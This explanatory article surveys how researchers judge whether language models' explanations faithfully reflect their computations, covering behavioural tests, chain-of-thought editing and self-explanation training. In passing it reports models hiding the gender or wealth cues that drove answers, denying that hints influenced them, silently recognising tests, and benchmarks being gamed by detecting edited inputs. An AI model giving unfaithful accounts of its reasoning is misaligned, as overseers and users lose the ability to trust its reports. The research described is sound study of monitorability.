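# Evaluating explanations of language models without ground truth about their internal computations

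## What can be seen inside a language model and what cannot

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and the people who use them often want to know why a model gave the answer it did. An explanation is any account of why, and it is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer. Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of how the model produced its answer. Nobody has that knowledge for almost every model in use, even though these models are ordinary programs on ordinary hardware and whoever runs one can record every step.

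### From prompt to answer

The program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists. In the standard design, the transformer, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay it out, each position in the text keeps a running total, and each layer adds to that total twice. An attention block computes a relevance weight for every position up to and including the current one and adds in a weighted mix of information from them. A feed-forward block then works on each position by itself. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts a whole layer in one line:

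$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the list of numbers at one position after layer $\ell$. After the last layer, $L$, the program rescales the list (LN), multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \operatorname{LN}(h_L))$$

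The model picks a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. One run through the layers is called a forward pass, and a long answer takes thousands of them.

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, such as the entries of $W_U$, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations, such as $h_{\ell}$, are intermediate results that the model computes anew for each input, and together they make up its internal state.

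*Kimi K3*, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and 93 layers, with 7,168 numbers in the running total at each position. One token therefore produces 93 × 7,168 values, about 667,000, from the running total alone. Every layer but one also sends the token through 16 small sub-networks with 3,072 intermediate values each, which adds 4.5 million. A prompt of a thousand tokens produces more than five billion numbers.

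Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can record all of its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and those of its successor on November 4, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page offers the newer weights for download. Researchers can also change activations mid-computation, which is one kind of intervention. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-line example on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Setting three chosen activations in one layer to 10 makes the model complete "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth".

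### Three meanings of "not observable"

Yet researchers regularly write that the computation cannot be observed. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness through behaviour because the computation is "not directly observable". Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses the same phrase to justify measuring proxies in place of faithfulness. The phrase conflates three separate problems: no access, no legibility and no uniqueness.

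The simplest obstacle is lack of access. Companies sell their strongest models through interfaces that take and return text but, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out, do not return activations. As of late 2026, these interfaces do not return all the text the models produce either. According to *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, customers get at most a summary of the model's reasoning, written by a different model. OpenAI's interface does not return the text of its models' reasoning. Releasing the weights or giving outside researchers internal access would remove this obstacle.

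Developers have complete access to the numbers inside their own models, but they still face the problem of legibility, which is that nobody knows what those numbers mean. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites the system cards (the technical reports released with a model) for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. In them, Anthropic's researchers used interpretability tools to investigate questions such as whether a model had recognized, without saying so, that it was being tested. They had no ground truth to check the tools against, so they hedged most of the examples.

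Engineers design a language model's training process, but not the mechanism that emerges from it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to interpret that mechanism part by part. A single neuron, one value inside a feed-forward block, tends to respond to several unrelated things. So do attention heads, the separate units inside an attention block. Whole layers are too coarse to be useful parts. Even on a simple task, a model can learn an unexpected method. Researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a function into waves, and the researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

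An explanation may not be unique even if it fits a complete recording of a computation, as an invented example shows. Two programs each take a whole number and print "even" or "odd". One checks whether the last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and the other divides by two and checks for a remainder. Their outputs always match, so we would have to look inside the programs to tell which one is running. But if a chip stores the number in binary and copies out the final bit, looking inside doesn't settle whether it reads the last digit or finds the remainder. The final bit is both the number's last binary digit and its remainder after division by two, so both descriptions fit every recorded value, and there is nothing left to record that would distinguish them.

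With a chip this small, the dispute may be only about words. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) takes up the question for neural networks by asking whether explanations of a network's mechanism are identifiable, meaning that only one of them meets the chosen criteria. More access distinguishes the two programs, because their inner workings differ, but it cannot decide between the two descriptions of the chip. Making a network's internals legible also starts with access, but most of the work comes after that.

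### Faithful and plausible explanations

Sun compares three forms of explanation on one fact-checking case. The claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, and the evidence mentions Los Angeles County. The first form marks the input words that mattered most, perhaps "Rodney", "California" and "USA". The second is a reason in ordinary prose, often written after the answer, such as that the evidence puts the riots in Los Angeles County and no county has more people. The third is a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. A fourth form, not among Sun's three, is the described mechanism, which names parts of the network and what they did, for instance which attention heads moved the county's name to the position where the model produced its verdict. Researchers call such a set of parts a circuit. A described mechanism is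 already about activations, whereas the other forms can be checked only after somebody decides what they imply about the computation.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Most later work relies on this distinction. A system trained to imitate human-written reasons will score well on plausibility, but its explanations may not be faithful. The paper's worst case is a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and believes it gives the model's real reasons.

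They also argued that people cannot grade faithfulness by reading explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to grade them would not need them. Better decisions by users don't show that explanations are faithful either. Suppose a tool highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights, and their accuracy would rise, even though every highlight is false as an account of the model. The argument about human graders doesn't cover a researcher who has deliberately built a mechanism into a model and so knows part of the answer without any explanation.

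Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness, without claiming that the assumptions are true. The most important, the model assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make identical decisions. An explanation is also unfaithful if using it to make decisions produces different decisions from the model's.

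Both tests give the wrong result on the even-number programs. A perfect explanation method would report "last digit" for one program and "division" for the other, and these correct reports would make it fail the first test. The explanation "it looks at the last digit" is false for the division program but predicts all of its outputs, so it would get a perfect score on the second test. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a parallel argument about scientists who train a model on a natural phenomenon and try to infer the phenomenon's structure from the model. Two models can compute the same outputs when only one is built like the phenomenon, and the scientists' checks give the same results for both. A scientist with the matching model believes something true only by luck, and the paper denies that this is knowledge.

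The assumption has some use, because real programs with different methods tend to give different outputs on some input, such as a number too long for the division routine, and a tester who finds that input can tell them apart. But it does not justify concluding that two programs work the same way because they agree on every input tried.

The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently, which makes it reasonable to explain a decision with a list of scored words. Sun's example fits this assumption poorly, because "Rodney" in the claim supports the verdict only by matching "Rodney" in the evidence.

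In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that all three assumptions fail for today's language models. They note, against the model assumption, that the same model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. This seems less damaging than their other two points, since a tester can compare probabilities over many runs. One is that removing a comma can change a model's answer, so it is unclear which inputs count as similar. The other is that models may still predict the sentiment of a review after researchers have deleted every word that expresses sentiment, which suggests that an answer can depend on what the model learned in training and hardly at all on the words in the input.

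Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to pass such tests outright. An explanation is simpler than the thing it explains, so it must be wrong on some inputs, and a critic who looks long enough will find one. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and called for measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or regions of the input.

### A machine with nothing hidden

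Even complete data about a system may not be enough to explain how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on a machine that engineers understand completely, the processor from the 1970s Atari game console. They simulated its 3,510 transistors exactly enough to log every transistor and wire, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated processor, then analysed the recordings with methods neuroscientists use to study brains.

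When Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time, as one might study brain damage, they found 186 whose loss stopped exactly one game. Those transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need while starting up, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any of them is specific to Donkey Kong. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording showed had any direct part in setting it. Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced brain-like rhythms, which were side effects of the computation.

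Other methods partly succeeded. Sorting transistors by their wiring identified the ones that hold the chip's state. A statistical test of whether one region's activity predicts another's correctly linked the registers (small stores of working data) to the accumulator, where results collect, but it missed influence in the other direction. Reducing all 3,510 signals to six components recovered the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

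None of the methods recovered the organisation that electrical engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from the registers to an arithmetic unit made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording could tell that the methods had missed it only because they already had this description. We have no such description of a language model to compare the results with.

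The study has limits as a guide to language models. The simulated chip only booted its games, so researchers could not give it inputs chosen to isolate one operation. Such experiments would have helped a great deal, according to the paper. People who study language models can write any prompt they like. But the chip was easier to study in most other respects, because it is small and deterministic, has one type of transistor, and was designed by people in named parts. It is fair to conclude that a complete recording plus standard analysis is not enough to understand such a system, though better methods might be.

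Researchers have responded to the missing ground truth in five main ways. The first is to check explanations against the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) states that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The second, favoured by Sharkey and colleagues among others, is to study the mechanism directly by taking the network apart and testing what each part does. The third is to have models report on their own internal states, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) studies whether they can monitor their own activations. The fourth is to build models whose mechanism is at least partly known and test explanation methods on them, much as Jonas and Kording proposed using a microprocessor to test the methods of neuroscience. The fifth comes from Herrewijnen and colleagues,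 who would judge explanations by whether they help people decide and act. They also require faithfulness, because it isn't safe to act on a false explanation.

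## The case for judging explanations by the model's behaviour

A behavioural test changes a model's input, or text the model has written, and scores an explanation by how the output changes. An example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) shows the appeal. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

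A hospital that planned to sort applicants with this model needed to know whether gender affects the model's decisions, and the decisions themselves show that it does. An engineer who hopes to repair the model may care which attention heads passed on information about the word "woman", but the model treats applicants unfairly whichever heads were involved. Supporters of behavioural tests can also argue that if two accounts of a mechanism predict the same output on every possible input, it is hard to say what a user loses by believing the wrong one.

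Matton and colleagues' test also needs only repeated samples of text, not access to weights or even probabilities, so it works on the closed models that most people use. It requires no theory of what any neuron represents, and nobody has to read the explanations and guess how faithful they are, which Jacovi and Goldberg had ruled out as a method. The gender swap also supplied a small piece of ground truth. Nothing else was different, so we know the swap reversed GPT-3.5's choice, even though we don't know everything that led it to choose the woman.

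Behavioural tests can also be inexpensive, though their cost varies. The simplest run the model twice per example. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, ran several tests and needed between 6 and 36 hours for one model on 100 examples of one task. Matton and colleagues used only 30 questions per dataset to save money. Even so, the tests need no equipment beyond that required to run the model. Together, these advantages explain why researchers use such proxies so widely.

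### Deleting the marked words

When an explanation is a set of marked words, the obvious test is to delete them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two scores:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $m(x)_j$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to its chosen answer $j$ on input $x$. The marked words are $r$, and $x \setminus r$ is the input without them. If the model relied on those words, deleting them should lower its confidence a lot, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. Keeping only those words should hardly lower its confidence, so a low sufficiency score is good. For methods that score every word instead of marking a few, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

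DeYoung and colleagues' results on movie reviews show why it is useful to measure how deleting words changes a model's confidence. They compared the model's attention weights with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's answers on altered copies of the input. The words with high attention weights matched the words people had marked better than LIME's did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). But deleting LIME's words lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for the attention words and 0.058 for words chosen at random. So attention gave the more plausible explanation, while LIME found the more influential words. Readers could not have learned this from the highlighted words alone. DeYoung and colleagues still called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question and offered their two faithfulness scores as a start.

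### Inserting a word

Deletion doesn't work on an explanation written in ordinary prose, because the explanation's words need not come from the input. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) insert words into the input instead. They count the new explanation as unfaithful if the inserted words change the model's answer but the explanation doesn't mention them.

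In one of their examples, the model had to determine whether "A tall person in a suit" follows from a description of a man in a black suit playing in a symphony. It answered "neutral", and its explanation was that not all men are tall. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to "contradiction", but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the colour.

Atanasova and colleagues trained a second model to find insertions that change the answer, and also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. Across three datasets, the highest shares of test examples on which these edits exposed an unfaithful explanation were 37%, 52% and 59%. They warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness, because the test covers only reasons for changed answers and depends on how well the second model finds insertions. The models they tested were also small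 and trained on explanations that people had written. They could largely dismiss the worry that explanations paraphrased the inserted word, because one of them read 800 cases by hand and found none that did.

The same paper includes a second test, which is closer to a test of sufficiency. It builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. Up to 40% of explanations failed on a dataset of common-sense judgements, but the method needs rules written for each dataset, and Atanasova and colleagues couldn't devise any for one of their three. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a similar but more general test, in which a model answers the question from the explanation alone, then answers again after the explanation is edited to support a different answer. The insertion test has been more widely used. For instance,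 *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses it to measure whether explanations have improved, with 20 insertions per example.

For example, a model might read "The hotel was quiet and near the station" and judge whether the guest would stay there again. The tester could then insert "suspiciously" before "quiet".

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
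|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| No | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Can't tell | 0.28 | 0.52 |

The model's answer changes from "yes" to "can't tell". Its new explanation is "The review describes the location but not the service." This explanation fails because it leaves out the word that changed the answer.

Had the model simply copied out the whole review as its explanation, it would have passed. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a model could get a perfect score this way on every example while telling us nothing about what mattered. They also object that the test looks only at the top answer. A shift from 49% to 51% counts as influence, and a shift from 1% to 49% doesn't. They measure the size of the shift instead, using the total variation distance between the probabilities before ($P$) and after ($Q$):

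$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

For the hotel this is ½(0.35 + 0.11 + 0.24) = 0.35. The faithfulness score is the correlation, over many edits, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Suppose three more insertions shift the hotel probabilities by 0.25, 0.05 and 0.03. If the explanations mention only the two words with the largest effects, the correlation is 0.96. If they mention only the words with shifts of 0.25 and 0.05, it is −0.15. Explanations that copy the whole input earn no credit, because they mention every inserted word regardless of its effect.

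The change of score can reverse the ranking of two results. On a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions, explanations from Meta's Llama 2 70B failed the original test only 24% of the time, the best result on any of the three datasets, but the correlation was 0.083, the worst. The explanations repeated so much of each question that they usually included the inserted word whether or not it had mattered. On the sentence-pair task from the "blue suit" example, the model's explanations failed slightly more often, at 29%, but the correlation was 0.411.

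Many closed models don't return probabilities, so Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, went back to recording only whether the top answer changed, but kept the correlation. This score, the phi-CCT, needs only text, and it accounted for 92% of the variation in the probability-based one. They also proved that a model whose mentions carry no information about influence can get a perfect score on the 2023 test but cannot score above zero on either correlation.

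The correlation still has a flaw, because it depends on how often the edits change the model's answer, and random insertions rarely do. Suppose a model mentions 60% of the words that changed its answer and 20% of the words that didn't. Its correlation is 0.41 if half the edits change the answer, but 0.21 if one in twenty does, even though it explains itself the same way in both cases. Siegel and colleagues propose another score that avoids this problem. They prompt the model for both brief and thorough explanations, and measure how well its mentions separate the words that changed its answer from those that didn't, regardless of the proportion of each.

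### From words to concepts

Few people want to know how a model responds to a stray adverb. They ask about things like gender, income or a patient's symptoms, and explanations usually refer to those too. Matton and colleagues therefore change one concept at a time. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them altered or removed. The causal effect of a concept on a question is the average distance between the model's answers before and after:

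$$\text{causal effect} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{KL}\big(P_k \,\|\, P_0\big)$$

Here $P_0$ is the distribution of the model's answers to the original question, and $P_k$ is the distribution once the concept takes the $k$-th of its $K$ alternative values. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They compared the concept's measured effect on the answers with its explanation-implied effect, which is how often the model's explanations cite the concept as a reason. Faithfulness on a question is the correlation between these two effects across the question's concepts. They sampled 50 responses per question and used a statistical model that pools evidence from similar concepts, since 50 samples alone give noisy estimates.

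One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model is asked who is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always answered that this couldn't be determined. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing and never their wealth, but wealth had a much larger measured effect (0.64) than the tasks did (0.03). When the wealth information was removed, GPT-4o often picked the man who was asking for help. The ambiguity it gave as its reason was therefore at most part of why it declined to choose. The mention of income seems to have made it more reluctant, which Matton and colleagues connect with the safety training that teaches models to avoid harmful answers.

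A faithfulness score alone would not have revealed that pattern, and the scores are imprecise. On these social-bias questions GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 ran from 0.42 to 1.00 and overlapped heavily with the others. The individual cases are more convincing. In a medical exam question about a cheerleader who had collapsed and was refusing food, Claude's explanations always cited the patient's vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, but never her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept, 0.32. The method depends on the rewriting model, which sometimes makes mistakes, and it can fail when two concepts are correlated.

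### Comparing the words behind the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that if an explanation is faithful, the input words that drove the answer should also drive the explanation. Their measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributed to producing the explanation, whether or not the explanation mentions that word.

The estimate uses Shapley values. A word's Shapley value, $\phi_j$, is the average change in an output's probability when that word joins different subsets of the other words. To make answers and explanations comparable, Parcalabescu and Frank divide each value by the total size of all of them:

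$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}$$

They do this for each token of the output and average over the tokens. The result is one list of contributions for the answer (prediction), $C(P)$, and another for the explanation, $C(E)$. The score is

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = 1 - \text{DIV}\big(C(P) \,\|\, C(E)\big)$$

where DIV is the cosine distance, so identical lists score 1 and unrelated ones 0. To take an invented case with three input words, suppose the contributions are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.2 for the answer and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the explanation. The score is 0.37, because the answer leaned mostly on the first word and the explanation on the third.

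CC-SHAP doesn't require anyone to write edits or search explanations for paraphrases, and it still works on a model that ignores edits. GPT-2, an old and weak model, barely reacted to them, and for that reason alone several of the tests Parcalabescu and Frank tried rated it 0% or 100% faithful. But CC-SHAP lacks some of the usual advantages of behavioural tests, because it takes about four minutes per example and needs output scores that are often unavailable for closed models. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Towards Transparent AI* that the computation needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of words, which is why Parcalabescu and Frank estimate them from samples. It is also unclear what should replace a removed word.

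Most of the average CC-SHAP scores that Parcalabescu and Frank report lie between −0.2 and 0.25, so answers and explanations seem to draw on the input in largely unrelated ways. Requiring them to draw on it in the same way may be too strict, though, because an explanation that correctly names one decisive word still needs the other words to build a sentence around it. An explanation can also draw on the right words but describe their role wrongly, which CC-SHAP would not detect. Parcalabescu and Frank claim only that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency, and they argue that the other tests also measure only that.

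### Predicting the model's other answers

All of these tests ask whether an explanation refers to, or draws on, the right parts of the input. Simulatability is how much the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do, which is closer to what users want from it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, from February 2026, turns it into a score called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG). A model answers a question and explains its answer. An observer, which is another language model, sees the question and the answer and predicts what the first model will answer to a similar question. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

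$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the observer's accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, for instance, the score would be 10 out of a possible 30 points, or 33%. A negative score would mean that the explanations misled the observer.

The similar questions come from existing datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover, income and moral dilemmas. Each differs from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions, five observers and 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

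Explanations from all 18 models raised observers' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. This gives NSG scores from 11.0% to 36.5%, so explanations from the highest-scoring models corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. A perfect score isn't always possible, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be fully predictable. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6% against a ceiling of 77.8%. The gain also varied widely by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

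Explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

The positive result might only show that any sensible rationale helps an observer, whatever its source. To check, the study replaced each explanation with one written by a model that came from another family but had given the same answer. Models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, even when the other model was stronger. The study takes this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of the advantage might come from the reasoning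 that many models write before they answer, but the Gemma models, which don't write any, had an advantage too.

That advantage was small. It was largest in the GPT-5 family, where a model's own explanations scored 35.9% and those of outsiders scored 31.7%. Across the five families, outsiders' explanations delivered between 88% and 95% of the gain that the models' own explanations did. Another capable model could therefore have supplied most of what makes these explanations useful from the question and the answer alone. Only the small remainder bears on whether a model's explanation draws on how it actually decided.

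### Training models to disclose what influenced them

If a test produces a score, developers can train a model to raise that score. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (July 2026) did this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They state that, without access to the computation behind an explanation, they use "observable influence as a proxy for internal computation".

Cheah and colleagues give the example of a model that reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. The training reward is therefore 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. They balanced the two kinds of case so that a model that always or never mentioned the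 insertion would average only 0.5.

Cheah and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. With random words as insertions, the phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. With hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", it rose to 0.66 and 0.61, and the improvement carried over to datasets that the models hadn't seen in training. In a separate experiment, they trained the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models got much better at this but still tended to leave the influence out of their explanations, often stating that the word had made no difference, which suggests that detecting an influence and disclosing it are separate skills.

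It is less clear that the models learned a general habit of disclosure. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.18 on hints, which is weak but higher than one would expect if it had only memorised a trick about adverbs. Training on hints did not help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues also labelled each insertion as influential or not before training and did not update the labels, although a model's decisions can change as it trains. They warn that part of the gain may come from decisions drifting towards the old labels rather than from better disclosure.

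### What a passed test supports

A model that passes many insertion tests tends to name influential factors of the kind tested, on inputs of the kind tested. If the testers had tried changing gender, the hospital could put some trust in an explanation that leaves gender out. But the tests measure how often explanations are right in this respect, so any single explanation may still be wrong.

The claim doesn't extend to factors that nobody thought to change. *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath) makes this criticism of all tests that target features chosen in advance. The claim also doesn't cover an explanation's further assertions about a factor. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that their score would not penalise an illogical explanation that mentioned the right words. For example, "It was suspiciously quiet, which suggests good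 soundproofing" would pass the hotel test.

Passing a behavioural test does not establish that an explanation describes the model's mechanism, as the example of the two programs that sort even numbers from odd showed. A user loses nothing by believing the wrong explanation only if it gives the same predictions as the right one on every input the user will meet, and no number of passed tests can guarantee that.

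Failing a test is stronger evidence than passing one, but it isn't conclusive either. Atanasova and colleagues concede that an inserted word may change an answer by shifting the model's focus to other words, so an explanation that cites those words might be right. They expect this to be rare but don't test it, and it can be hard to detect. In an example from the 2025 paper by Siegel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B gave a 99.8% probability that a passage about an older man sweeping the ground near a building left it open whether he was outdoors. With "greyish" inserted before "building", it gave a 93.8% probability that he was outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, which the test marks as unfaithful. The outputs are consistent with the colour changing the answer directly, but also with it making the model read the whole scene as an exterior and so give more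 weight to the sweeping.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

A more general objection is that an edited input, such as a review with half its words deleted, is unlike almost anything in a model's training data. If the model's confidence falls, the cause may be the loss of important words or just the strangeness of what remains. Sun lists this problem among the known weaknesses of comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

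*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that an explanation's score can rise sharply without the explanation improving. The scores it examines measure behaviour on cut-up inputs that no user would ever send. The researchers added a detector that let the system treat these inputs differently from ordinary ones. On one dataset, comprehensiveness for words marked at random rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's performance on the task stayed the same.

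Designers of later tests have tried to keep their inputs natural. For their 2024 paper, Siegel and colleagues had a language model judge the random insertions and kept the most sensible 20%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* criticises both random words and rewritten concepts, and reports that the method of Matton and colleagues produced medically inconsistent patients when applied to breast cancer records. Its own pairs of real records avoid that problem, but when two features differ within a pair, the test can't show which one changed the answer. NSG still works because it scores only the prediction, but unlike the gender swap, it can't identify the factor an explanation omitted.

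The choice of inputs may also partly explain why researchers disagree about whether larger models explain themselves better. In 2025, Siegel and colleagues tested 75 open models with inserted words and found that larger models did better. Matton and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 highest, although it was the weakest of their three models. Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend, and NSG rose with size in the Qwen and Gemma families but not among the closed models.

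Nguyen and colleagues prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another, unless the model gives the same output for every input that fits the explanation. For example, the explanation for a model's decision to reject a loan application might be that the applicant's income is low. If the model rejects all low-income applicants without savings but accepts some with savings, that explanation is sufficient among people without savings but insufficient among the general public.

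In their own test, the model itself writes alternative inputs that would fit its explanation, and the researchers check whether its answers to them match its original answer. Explanations proved insufficient even when the model chose the inputs, and larger or more capable models did no better. This is compatible with the gains in NSG, because an explanation can correct a third of an observer's mistakes without determining the model's answer.

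## Behavioural tests of written reasoning

A chain of thought can influence a model's answer because the model writes it first, whereas a reason written after the answer cannot. Through the attention blocks, the model computes each later token, including those of the answer, partly from the reasoning it has already written. For example, a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm only needs to add three numbers once it has written that the hypotenuse is 13 cm.

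But the attention blocks can draw on the question just as easily. A model could get its answer directly from the question and write a chain that happens to reach the same result. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studies this with models trained on synthetic problems and distinguishes chains that are merely consistent with the answer from chains that the answer depends on. Models were more likely to use the written steps when their training data contained little noise and when the steps differed a lot in difficulty, which made skipping one harder to learn.

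A chain of thought that affects the answer can still leave out other influences on it. Suppose a hint in the prompt leads a model to write a bad argument, and the argument leads it to the hinted answer. The chain is part of the cause, but a reader learns nothing about the hint from it. Researchers therefore test both whether the written steps influenced the answer and whether something unwritten did.

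### Editing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited a model's chains of thought and checked whether its answers changed. They tested a chatbot model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks and collected 100 chains per question, most of them three to six sentences long.

The early-answering test cuts off the model's chain of thought after each sentence and makes the model answer from what is left. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences did not change the outcome. The score is the area above a curve that plots how often the shortened chains lead to the same answer as the full chain. A score of 0 means that cutting the chain never changed the answer.

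In the added-mistakes test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the first model's reasoning to contain an error, and the first model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The first model correctly concluded that 7.2% of the people have at least four. When the 24% in its reasoning was changed to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

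| Task | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| School science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The same model relied heavily on its written reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science. A model can rely on its reasoning without benefiting much from it. Reliance was second highest for the logic problems on both tests, although writing out the reasoning improved accuracy on them by only one point.

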